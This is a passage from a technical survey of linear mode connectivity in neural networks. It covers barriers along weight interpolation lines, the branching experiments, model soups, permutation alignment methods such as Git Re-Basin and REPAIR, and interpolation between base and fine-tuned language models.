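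Depth alone does not explain why the error also stays high. In a deep ReLU network that starts near zero and has no biases (numbers added to a layer's outputs), the outputs at position a are about aʳ times the final outputs. The network picks the class with the largest output, and shrinking all the outputs by the same factor doesn't change which one is largest. So even a short way along the line, the network should make almost the same predictions as it does at the end of training.

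Wang and colleagues explain the error plateau with the biases in the last layer. These grow in proportion to a, whereas the signal from the weights grows as aʳ and is therefore much smaller at first. Suppose that in the trained network, the weights give the correct class a lead of 10, while the biases give another class a lead of 1. At position a, the correct class wins only if 10aʳ is greater than a, or

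a > 0.1^(1/(r − 1))

With 4 layers, this happens 46% of the way along the line, with 10 layers at 77%, and with 16 layers at 86%. Before that point, the network assigns the example to the class with the largest bias.

Wang and colleagues prove this for deep networks with small initial weights. With k classes of equal size, the interpolated network soon assigns every example to the same class, so its error is 1 − 1/k, or 90% for ten classes. Over much of this plateau, the loss also stays close to ln k, its value for random guessing. The plateau gets longer with depth if the other quantities in the bound stay about the same.

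Wang and colleagues trace the different biases of equal-sized classes to the order in which the network learns the classes. Under gradient flow, a class's bias rises if the network assigns too little total probability to that class and falls if it assigns too much. At first, every class gets a probability of about 1/k on every example, and the biases do not change. Once the network has learned one class, it gives that class a probability near 1 on its own examples but still about 1/k on the others. The total is then too high, so the class's bias falls. In their simple model, the last class the network learns ends up with the largest bias.

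To test the theory, they trained ten-layer networks on MNIST and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Networks without biases had much shorter error plateaus or none. For networks with biases, they also multiplied the bias in layer h by aʰ instead of a, so that the bias terms grew at the same rate as the signal. This shortened the error plateau considerably. Neither change had much effect on the loss curve, so biases explain the error plateau better than the loss plateau. Smaller initial weights and greater depth lengthened both plateaus.

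The theory does not fully account for Frankle's results. Its proof requires small initial weights, but Wang and colleagues also observed plateaus with standard initialization. Their experiments used networks without batch normalization, which ResNets normally use. Batch normalization can cancel a change in a layer's overall scale, so the factor aʳ does not apply directly to ResNets.

### A smooth line does not mean that training is easy

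Random labels are much harder to learn than correct ones, because the network has to memorize them. Lucas and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST with random ones, in steps of 2.5 percentage points. The loss along the straight line remained monotone at every level. When they varied the number of training examples, the loss spiked sharply during some training runs but was still smooth along the straight line.

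Wang and colleagues make the same point mathematically. They construct a function that is NP-hard to minimize, so no known algorithm can minimize it efficiently in every case. Yet the function falls along a smooth, convex curve on the straight line from a suitable starting point to its minimum. Conversely, gradient descent can easily follow the floor of their circular valley, even though the straight line from start to end goes over a hill.

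Vlaar and Frankle tested whether the shape of the loss along this line predicts how accurate the trained network will be. For their standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loss had a plateau along the line. They then changed one or sometimes a few parts of the training at a time and compared the shape with test accuracy.

| Change in training | Shape of the line | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on ImageNet | no barrier | higher |
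| Fewer training examples | no barrier | lower |
| No batch normalization | no barrier | lower |
| More weight decay | plateau | lower |
| Little or no weight decay | barrier in some runs | lower |

A network with no barrier on its line could be more or less accurate than one with a barrier. The experiment with three fixed learning rates also did not support the idea that a smoother line means a better network, since the rate of 0.01 led to the highest accuracy. Lucas and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship. Their MNIST networks averaged 97.1% accuracy when the loss fell monotonically along the line and 96.9% when it did not.

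Vlaar and Frankle also moved one block of layers at a time from its initial to its final weights while keeping all other layers at their final weights. Some blocks had clear barriers even though the line for the whole network was flat. Training those blocks with a lower learning rate removed the barriers but substantially reduced accuracy. Deeper ResNets had higher barriers in their blocks and were more accurate.

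Vlaar and Frankle also took runs without weight decay whose lines had a barrier, set a network to the weights at the barrier's peak, and trained it from there. Its initial loss was higher than with random weights, but it learned faster and reached a higher test accuracy than a network trained from scratch. The line from the peak to the new solution had no barrier.

So a point with high loss is not necessarily a bad place to start training. Peaks may have no special advantage, because other points far enough along the line often gave similar improvements. All of these points mix the initial weights with those of a trained network, so they may contain useful information even though they perform badly.

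The shape of the loss curve along the line from the initial weights is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network was to train or how well it performs, though it is useful for testing theories of plateaus. Lines that start at later checkpoints are better for learning whether a run took a detour.

### Lines in recent models

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard tried the original experiment on small, plain physics-informed networks with two hidden layers, trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. They did ten runs for each combination of two versions of the loss and three scales of initial weights, and the loss fell steadily on all 60 lines. Lucas and colleagues likewise found no failures at that learning rate without batch normalization.

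Experiments on large language models often start the line at a model that has already finished its main training. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) interpolated between base models and their instruct versions, which developers train further to follow instructions. For four pairs of models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss on Wikipedia text rose steadily from the base end to the instruct end, with no barrier. The total rise was 0.04 to 0.09 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

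*Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) also found no sharp barriers between base and further-trained models, or between smaller models distilled from them. The loss again rose toward the further-trained end. Both studies measured the loss on general text, which suits base models better, so the rise doesn't mean that the extra training failed. These measurements show that the weights along each line still work as a language model, but they don't show whether the loss used in the extra training fell along it.

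Wang found much larger rises in other models. The loss rose by 2.68 nats between the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats between Qwen2.5-1.5B and two versions that had been trained much further on code or mathematics. The weights of these specialized models had also moved much further from the base model than those of the instruct models.

These rises may not all be barriers between working models. Wang interpolated the transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up most of the model. If the layers that convert text into numbers and back stayed at the specialized model's weights, the other end of the line was a hybrid, not the base model. The largest rises from changing a single block fit this explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing the block next to the output layer raised the loss by 2.76 nats, while changing most of the middle blocks had almost no effect.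 In the code model, the largest rise, 9.09 nats, came from changing the first block.

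## When do two training runs end with a barrier between them?

Two copies of a network can start from identical weights, train on the same data in different orders, and still end with a high barrier between them. If the copies share the first few percent of training before they separate, the barrier often disappears. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network share far more of their training, so averaging their weights often works. Some fine-tuned models still end in separate basins, however, and models in different basins may have learned different rules.

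### The branching experiment

To find out when a run becomes committed to a basin, Frankle and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations of the images.
4. Measure the error along the straight line between the two final networks.

They repeated this for many values of k, using three initializations and three pairs of data orders each time. With k = 0, the copies shared only their initial weights, and the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network for MNIST, where it rose by less than one percentage point. The table shows when the rise in test error fell below the 2% cut-off.

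| Network | Dataset | No barrier if the copies separate after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

For the two ImageNet networks, the barrier was slightly higher on the training images. On those images, ResNet-50 passed the cut-off later, and Inception-v3 did not pass it at any branching point tested.

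Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. As a control, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full training run after every branching point and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were almost identical to those in the original runs, so the shorter training time was not the cause.

The copies can end up in the same basin even if they separate outside it. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Frankle found barriers on the straight lines to the final weights from checkpoints well after the branching points in the table. The two experiments measured barriers differently, but the gap in training time is large.

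*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a deeper network, a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and again the average loss along the line was lower when the copies separated later.

### Barriers and pruning

Frankle and colleagues used the same test to study why pruning sometimes fails. They pruned by training a network, deleting its smallest weights, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and training again. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network contains small subnetworks that could have reached full accuracy if trained alone from the start.

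A LeNet subnetwork with 3.5% of the weights came within 0.1 percentage points of the full network's accuracy. The ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks fell short by 3.2 and 2.8 points, and the ImageNet subnetworks by 2.4. The sparsest subnetworks reached full accuracy only if two copies trained with different data orders ended without a barrier between them.

Resetting the weights to their values from early in training, instead of their initial values, let the subnetworks reach full accuracy and removed the barriers between their copies. This is a correlation across networks, so it doesn't show that the barriers lower accuracy.

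### A ridge between the copies

In the two-weight landscape, a tiny early difference can decide where a run ends. The starting points (0.5, −0.499) and (0.5, −0.501) lie on opposite sides of the line w₁ = −w₂. Under gradient flow, both runs first head toward the saddle at the origin, then turn in opposite directions. They end near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a barrier of 1 between them. A small nudge later in the run does not have this effect. Once a run has reached (0.5, 0.5), it would have to be displaced by about 0.71 to cross the line.

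Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, propose a similar picture for deep networks, in which training descends a mountainside with ridges at different heights. Copies of a network that separate near the top can go down on opposite sides of a high ridge, while copies that separate further down are already on the same side of it and can have only lower ridges between them.

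Researchers trained two copies of ResNet-20 and tracked the training error on the straight line between them. When the copies separated at initialization, a wide barrier of high error lay between them throughout training. When they separated after the first epochs, their error fell together at first, but a lower barrier appeared within 10 to 20 epochs and lasted until the end. When they separated much later, the error rose only slightly between them. Copies that separated earlier also ended at a wider angle to each other, whether measured from the origin or from the point where they separated.

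These observations are consistent with this picture, but each measures the loss along only one straight line. A ridge on that line may not extend far in other directions, so a curved low-loss path might still connect the copies.

Singh and colleagues also estimate the barrier's height from the distance between the copies and the Hessians at their final weights. If Δ is the difference between the two weight vectors, and H_A and H_B are the Hessians, the estimate at position a on the line is

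½a(1 − a) Δᵀ[aH_A + (1 − a)H_B]Δ

If the two Hessians are similar, this is largest at the midpoint, where it equals ⅛ΔᵀHΔ. So the barrier should be higher when the copies are further apart or the loss is sharper in the direction between them. For ResNet-20, the estimates were in roughly the right range, and they were more accurate when only one layer's weights changed along the line.

The formula can overestimate the barrier by a factor of four. It predicts 4 instead of 1 for the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 1.27 instead of 0.316 for (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). This happens because the formula assumes that the loss keeps curving upward from each end, while the real loss has to level off and come back down. Moving the solutions closer together doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. If both ends are exact minima, the gradient is zero at both, which makes the formula's main term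 no larger than the third-order terms it leaves out.

### One changed weight is enough

In the branching experiment, the two copies receive different noise at every step after they separate, so a barrier could result from thousands of small differences or from the first few. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained a network up to some point, copied it, and made a single small change to the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order, so any difference at the end came from that one change.

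The size of the change was measured relative to the network's random initial weights. In some runs the change pointed along the gradient of an extra minibatch, and in others it was random noise.

For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training led to a large barrier at the end. Changing a single weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, while the learning rate was still warming up. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the initial scale, produced a barrier.

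At the start of training, the direction of the change hardly mattered. Later, the network tolerated random changes better than changes along a minibatch gradient, so tolerance of one kind of change doesn't guarantee tolerance of another.

Kwok and colleagues compared the final networks in four ways.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | the two sets of weights | grew during training, but not exponentially |
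| Loss barrier | the line between the networks | high after early changes, low after most later ones |
| Loss barrier after alignment | the same, after reordering hidden units to match | no lower than before |
| Angular CKA | the outputs of the last block of layers, as an angle from 0 to 90 degrees | larger after earlier and larger changes |

The last two rows suggest that the copies learned different functions, not just different arrangements of the same units, but a better alignment method might still have lowered the barriers.

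In ResNet-20, small and large initial changes led to nearly the same distance between runs during training, so the size of the change must have stopped mattering very early. The lack of exponential growth is surprising because, if training behaved like a linear system, a change of size ε would grow as εe^(λt), where the rate λ depends on the sharpness of the loss. The gap between the two runs in the two-weight example grows roughly like this near the saddle.

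A longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower design all made the network less sensitive, while Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. Combining a wide design with a long warmup reduced sensitivity more than either did alone, but early changes still led to barriers.

*Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) also found that Adam increased barriers. Networks without nonlinearities had almost no barriers when trained using SGD with momentum, even with eight layers, but Adam produced barriers in shallower networks. With SGD, making the units more like ReLUs raised the barriers in deep networks but had little effect in networks with one hidden layer. Adam does not always lead to barriers, however, since Frankle and colleagues trained LeNet with it and found none.

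### What settles in the first epochs?

The early phase is also when the network's linear approximation changes fastest. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one example changes the network's outputs for others. They measured how fast the kernel turns by computing one minus the cosine similarity between kernels 0.4 epochs apart.

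In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel changed direction quickly at first, then at a slow, steady rate. The barrier between copies disappeared if they separated around the time of this slowdown. It was close to zero for copies that separated after two or three epochs, or after up to five in some experiments. The pattern was the same at a constant learning rate, so cuts in the learning rate did not cause it.

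Fort and colleagues also tested how useful the kernel was at each point in training. They trained a network normally for a while, replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights, and trained that instead. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of switching at initialization. The linear version matched normal training if the switch came after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs.

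This may explain the missing barriers. With squared error or cross-entropy, the loss of a model that is linear in its weights is convex, so no two solutions can have a barrier between them. If a network behaved exactly like its linear approximation from the branching point onward, its copies would always end in the same basin.

The timing doesn't quite fit, because the barriers disappeared long before the linear version could match normal training. It fits better at very low learning rates, where normal training outperformed the linear version only during the first few epochs and this advantage shrank along with the barrier. At ordinary learning rates, linear behavior is enough to prevent a barrier but apparently not necessary.

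Copies in the same basin still disagreed on some test images. The later they separated, the less they disagreed, even when they separated late enough to have no barrier between them.

### Why fine-tuned models often share a basin

Fine-tuning several models from one pretrained network resembles the branching experiment with a very large k. The main difference is that the data and often the loss change at the branching point.

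Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared image classifiers that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet with classifiers that started from random weights. The tasks included photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the pretrained network, but a clear barrier between two models trained from scratch, even if both started from the same random weights.

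The fine-tuned models also made similar mistakes and had similar hidden-layer outputs. For clip art, the distance between their weights was 178, compared with 822 for the models trained from scratch. But for chest X-rays, the two distances were much closer, at 200 and 255, and still only the models trained from scratch had a barrier, so distance alone can't explain it.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained starting point "the single most important factor" in connectivity between fine-tuned models. It attributes this to the small changes that fine-tuning usually makes.

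A calculation shows why small changes help, even when the models learn different tasks. Suppose two models start from w₀ and each takes one gradient step, on losses L₁ and L₂. The average of their weights is

w₀ − η · ½[∇L₁(w₀) + ∇L₂(w₀)]

If two models start from the same weights and each takes one gradient step of the same size on its own loss, averaging their weights gives exactly one step on the average of the two losses. Over many steps, the two models compute their gradients at different weights, so the equality no longer holds. Crisostomi uses a related idea, treating the difference between a fine-tuned model and its starting point as an approximate gradient.

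### Model soups

If the loss is convex in the region that contains several models, the loss of their average is at most the average of their losses. Convexity alone doesn't make the averaged model better than the best of them. But if the models' errors are partly independent, averaging cancels some of those errors, as it does for checkpoints on opposite walls of a valley.

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested this with CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and text. The researchers fine-tuned 72 copies of it on ImageNet with different learning rates, data alterations and other settings. A uniform soup averages the weights of all 72 models. A greedy soup starts with the most accurate model and tries the others in order of accuracy, adding each one to the average only if accuracy on held-out images does not drop. The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet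 and on five datasets with different kinds of images.

| Method | ImageNet | Other five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup used only five of the models. An ensemble averages the models' outputs instead of their weights, so it has to run every model on each image, while a soup takes no more compute to run than a single model. With 58 versions of a much larger image model, the greedy soup kept 14 and reached 90.94% accuracy, compared with 90.72% for the model that did best on the held-out images.

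Averaging two fine-tuned models helped more when the angle between the directions they had moved from the pretrained weights was larger, up to about 90 degrees. This would be expected if the models' errors were partly independent. But the models must not move too far from those weights. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers mainly between models fine-tuned with high learning rates. Those models were also less accurate, so the greedy method left them out.

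On four text classification tasks, the greedy soup improved two pretrained language models, BERT by at most 0.7 points and T5 by 0.1 to 1.4 points.

### Barriers between different rules

BERT also provides a clear exception to the rule that fine-tuned models share a basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined versions of BERT fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the initial weights of a new output layer. The models performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but large barriers separated some of them.

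To see what the models had learned, Juneja and colleagues tested them on sentence pairs that defeat simple shortcuts. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" contains the same words as "The judge thanked the lawyer", but neither follows from the other. Some models relied on shared words and failed on such pairs, while others took sentence structure into account. Models of the same kind usually had little or no barrier between them, but high barriers separated the two kinds.

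The models were grouped by the largest barrier between any two points on the line, not just between its ends. A model's group predicted its performance on the difficult pairs much better than the sharpness at its solution did. Models that detected paraphrases also split into separate groups, as did models that judged grammar. The groups differed somewhat in ordinary test performance too, so the shortcut may not be the only difference between them.

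Longer fine-tuning did not bring the groups together. On the paraphrase task, some models near the edge of the shortcut group moved toward the other group, but those near the center of either group settled more firmly into it.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained two networks to use different rules. They trained the first, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box whose position indicated the correct class. This network relied on the box, and its accuracy fell sharply when the boxes moved to random positions. The second network, trained without boxes, did not rely on them. The straight line between the two networks had a barrier, even after alignment, although a simple curve of low loss joined them.

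Lubana and colleagues conclude that if two models have a barrier between them that symmetries can't explain, they must rely on different features of the input. The condition about symmetries is essential because in the two-weight network, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) compute the same function and still have a barrier between them.

Fine-tuning often leaves a model in its original basin, so training on clean data may not stop it from relying on a misleading cue. Lubana and colleagues therefore developed a fine-tuning method that looks for a solution across a barrier from the original model. In tests with artificial cues, the method reduced reliance on the cue more than other recent methods did.

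The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence and doesn't show that two models use the same rule, since even copies of one network in the same basin make different predictions on some inputs.

### Does more pretraining make fine-tuning more stable?

Kwok and colleagues also applied single changes during fine-tuning. Pretrained networks tolerated much larger changes than randomly initialized ones, and earlier and larger changes again led to higher barriers. For a ResNet-50 that switched between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more pretraining made fine-tuning more stable. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 was also more stable than the reverse.

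Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a version of BERT with public checkpoints, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were highest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. Kwok and colleagues suggest that the model had become too specialized to its pretraining data, but did not test this. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on math problems, longer pretraining could also make it less stable.

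Image classifiers whose weights ended further apart tended to have higher barriers between them, but there was little or no such relationship in the fine-tuned language models. A small distance between the weights of two language models therefore does not guarantee that they will average well.

### Mixing fast and slow reasoning models

Some recent language models that behave very differently can still be interpolated successfully. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) interpolated between the Instruct version of Qwen3-4B, which gives short answers, and the Thinking version, which reasons at length first. They also interpolated between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model based on it. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of math problems.

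| Share of the reasoning model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4 | 81.0 | 85.3 | 89.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.6 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 66.2 | 67.3 |

None of the mixtures collapsed. With a share of 0.7, the Qwen3 mixture did better than either original model and used fewer words than the Thinking version.

Because the weights of the two Qwen3 models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, Yang and colleagues conclude that the models share a basin. The accuracy figures are better evidence for this, since two solutions can have a high cosine similarity and still have a barrier between them. In the two-weight network, the solutions (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01) have a cosine similarity above 0.9999, but the barrier between them is about 4.1. High accuracy at a few points doesn't rule out a loss barrier either, since a model's loss can rise while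 most of its final answers stay correct.

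## How much of the barrier comes from symmetries of the network?

Two networks that share the early part of training can have no barrier between them. For independently trained networks, reordering the hidden units of one to match the other's sometimes removes the barrier. It removes almost all of the barrier in very wide image classifiers, but much of it usually remains at ordinary width. Transformers need other transformations besides reordering.

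A network with two hidden ReLU units shows how reordering can create a barrier. It computes the absolute value of its input:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

A network with two ReLU hidden units and no biases computes |x| when its input weights are 1 and −1 and both output weights are 1. Swapping the two units changes the input weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes |x|. The average of these two settings has input weights that are both 0, so it outputs zero for every input. With squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, the loss is 0 at both ends of the straight line between the settings and 1 at the midpoint. Swapping the units back before interpolating makes the two ends identical and removes the barrier.

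### The permutation conjecture

The n hidden units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways, and random initial weights favor none of them. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate that ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 equivalent arrangements. Two separate runs will almost never arrive at matching arrangements.

*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) conjectures that the barriers between SGD solutions come from mismatches in the order of their hidden units. Formally, for every sufficiently wide network there is a set that contains an SGD solution with high probability, and for any two members of the set, some reordering of one leaves almost no barrier on the straight line to the other. The paper does not consider the rescaling of ReLU units because SGD tends to balance the weights on either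 side of a unit, but does not favor any order of the units.

"The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks" conjectures that the barrier between two SGD solutions would probably vanish if the hidden units of one were suitably reordered. It proves this for networks with one wide hidden layer, but only before training, when the weights are random. It also compares barriers between independently trained networks with barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network, using more than 3,000 trained networks, and finds similar heights. For deep networks this is weak evidence, because both kinds of line pass through weights that do no better than random guessing, and many other causes could produce the same height.

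Depth strongly affected barriers before any reordering. On MNIST, the barrier was 0.02 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.89 for ResNet-18, even though ResNet-18 was more accurate. In shallow networks, the barrier grew with width until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, and then shrank.

The conjecture is difficult to refute, since a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable order exists. But it can't hold for every low-loss setting of the weights, as Ainsworth and colleagues showed by constructing solutions that no reordering can connect by a barrier-free line. SGD doesn't normally find such solutions, so whether the conjecture holds depends on how networks are trained as well as on their design.

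### Matching units by their weights

To find a good order, Ainsworth and colleagues look for the reordering π that brings network B closest to network A. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so in

‖A − π(B)‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2A·π(B)

only the last term depends on π. Minimizing the distance is therefore the same as maximizing the inner product A·π(B).

In the |x| example, the score for pairing two units is the product of their input weights plus the product of their output weights. Each pair in the same position scores 0 and each pair in different positions scores 2, so the method swaps the units.

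With one hidden layer, this is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs when every pairing has a known value. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in a time that grows as the cube of the number of units. With two or more hidden layers, the best order in one layer depends on the order in the next, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard. Their method, weight matching, handles one layer at a time:

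1. Pick a hidden layer and keep the order of all the others fixed.
2. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B by how similar their incoming and outgoing weights are.
3. Solve the assignment problem for that layer and reorder B's units accordingly.
4. Move on to another layer, and repeat until no layer changes.

The inner product never falls between steps, and the number of orders is finite, so the process must stop. It may stop at an order that isn't the best one.

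Weight matching uses no data and takes seconds to minutes. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried matching units by their outputs on training images, and a much slower method that searches for the order with the lowest loss at the midpoint. The slow method gave slightly lower barriers than the other two.

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier between ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width, but the barrier shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero only at 32 times the usual number of channels. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

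Connectivity also developed gradually during training. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find suitable orders of the units early in a run, so a network's design and initialization aren't enough for their methods to work.

### Why averaged units lose their signal

Even well-matched units are rarely identical, and averaging them weakens their signals. Suppose the inputs to two matched units have a variance of 1 over the dataset, and their correlation is r. In the first hidden layer, the corresponding unit at the midpoint receives the average of the two inputs, whose variance is

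(1 + r) / 2

In the unaligned |x| networks, the first unit receives x in one network and −x in the other. The correlation r between these inputs is −1, so the variance at the midpoint is zero. If the units match perfectly, r is 1 and the midpoint keeps the full variance.

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that aligned units typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. If every layer kept 70%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the measured variance also shrinks with depth, which Jordan and colleagues call variance collapse. In a 35-layer network, the variance was close to zero by the last layer, so the activations there were nearly the same for every input. In VGG and ResNet-50, the variance fell more than tenfold. Biases can then outweigh the weakened signal, as they do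 on the error plateaus between initial and final weights.

REPAIR sets each unit's mean and standard deviation to the weighted averages of their values in the two original networks. For a first-layer unit at the midpoint whose activations in those networks have a correlation of 0.4, it multiplies the signal by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. The method estimates the corrections from about 5,000 training examples and can build them into the existing weights, so the network's architecture doesn't change.

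The table shows accuracy in percent halfway between aligned networks.

| Network | Dataset | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider, layer normalization | CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
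| ResNet-50, twice as wide | ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

The original ResNet-18 networks were 95.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the remaining gap is about 1.5 percentage points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gap shrank from 76 points to 20.

The two rows for wide ResNet-20 networks explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree. Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier in their ResNets, while an earlier study of standard ResNets had found a large one. Jordan and colleagues argue that this is because Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalization with layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales the signal afresh for every input, so any weakening of the signal in one layer doesn't carry over into the next. Batch normalization uses fixed constants after training, so it can't compensate for the weakening.

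However, the corrected networks are not on the straight line between the originals. For standard ResNets, REPAIR shows that good networks lie near the line, but the barrier on the line remains. The correlation of 0.4 between matched units is also evidence that unit order alone doesn't explain barriers. It would be close to 1 if the two networks had learned the same units in different orders.

### Very wide networks can average well without alignment

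Width may matter for a reason unrelated to reordering neurons. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of pairs of very wide networks without reordering their neurons first. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the averaged network lost with and without weight matching.

| Network | Dataset | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
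| Fully connected, 16 times wider | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, 16 times wider | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, 16 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The table shows that averaging very wide networks can work well without reordering. It doesn't establish that reordering is harmful, because each figure is the mean of only three pairs and the results varied considerably.

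A wider version of the |x| network shows how this can happen. Suppose it has four hidden units, and that network A uses only the first two and network B only the last two, with all unused weights set to zero. At the midpoint, every weight in use is half its original size, so each pair of units contributes ¼|x|. The total output is ½|x|, which is the right function at half the scale. If the two networks had instead used the same two units in opposite orders, their average would output zero.

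Ito and colleagues generalize this to deeper networks. If the two networks use almost entirely separate units, and the weights of each nearly ignore the signals of the other, then the output of layer ℓ at the midpoint is

(½)^ℓ (f_A + f_B)

where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the same layer in the original networks. The average network makes the same predictions as an ensemble of the two, but with much smaller outputs unless normalization restores them. This hardly affects accuracy, but it makes the network underconfident and raises its cross-entropy. To remove most of the loss barrier, Ito and colleagues had to multiply the outputs by a constant, which they fitted on a fifth of the test images. As with REPAIR, the low loss belongs to a corrected network.

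The effect also depends on strong weight decay, which leaves most units nearly inactive. When Ito and colleagues reduced the weight decay coefficient from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

The average of two wide networks can have low loss either because their units match or because the networks use separate units that barely interfere. A low barrier at extreme width is therefore not by itself evidence for the permutation conjecture.

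### A small gain near the endpoints

A short step toward an aligned network can slightly improve accuracy, even though the midpoint is usually the worst place on the line. Kiss and colleagues reported this effect, which they call BUMP, in ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained 100 networks at each of three widths, formed 50 pairs per width and aligned each pair by weight matching. They then moved each network a small, fixed fraction of the way toward its partner (10% for the widest networks). They chose the fractions using training images, so the gains on test images do not come from picking the best point afterward.

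The table shows the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Direction of the step | 4 times wider | 8 times wider | 16 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward an aligned network | +0.053 | +0.118 | +0.181 |
| Toward the same network, unaligned | −0.041 | −0.041 | −0.073 |
| In a random direction | −0.009 | −0.012 | −0.002 |

A gain of 0.181 points is about 18 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. It is small but consistent, and the comparisons show that it depends on alignment. The gain was smaller at 32 times the usual width than at 16 times, and it was negligible at the usual width or twice that.

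The gain doesn't seem to come from the network picking up its partner's knowledge. When the step corrected a mistake, the partner had the right answer in 41 cases on average, and an unrelated third network had it in 39. Adding random noise to the network's outputs didn't reproduce the gain. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner provides a kind of informed regularization, but they have not identified the mechanism. After they deleted 95% of the weights, which reduced the networks' accuracy to about 75%, the gain grew to about 1.5 points.

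### Networks of ordinary width

A standard ResNet-20 has at most 64 channels in a layer, and weight matching leaves a large barrier between two such networks. The algorithm may be failing to find a better order for the channels. Checking every order is infeasible, because 64 channels alone can be ordered in about 10^89 ways.

Another possibility is that narrow networks learn different features, so no reordering of their units matches them well. The moderate correlations between aligned units suggest this, as do two earlier results. Alignment did not lower the barriers that Kwok and colleagues produced with tiny changes to one network early in training, and it did not remove the barrier that Lubana and colleagues found between networks relying on different cues.

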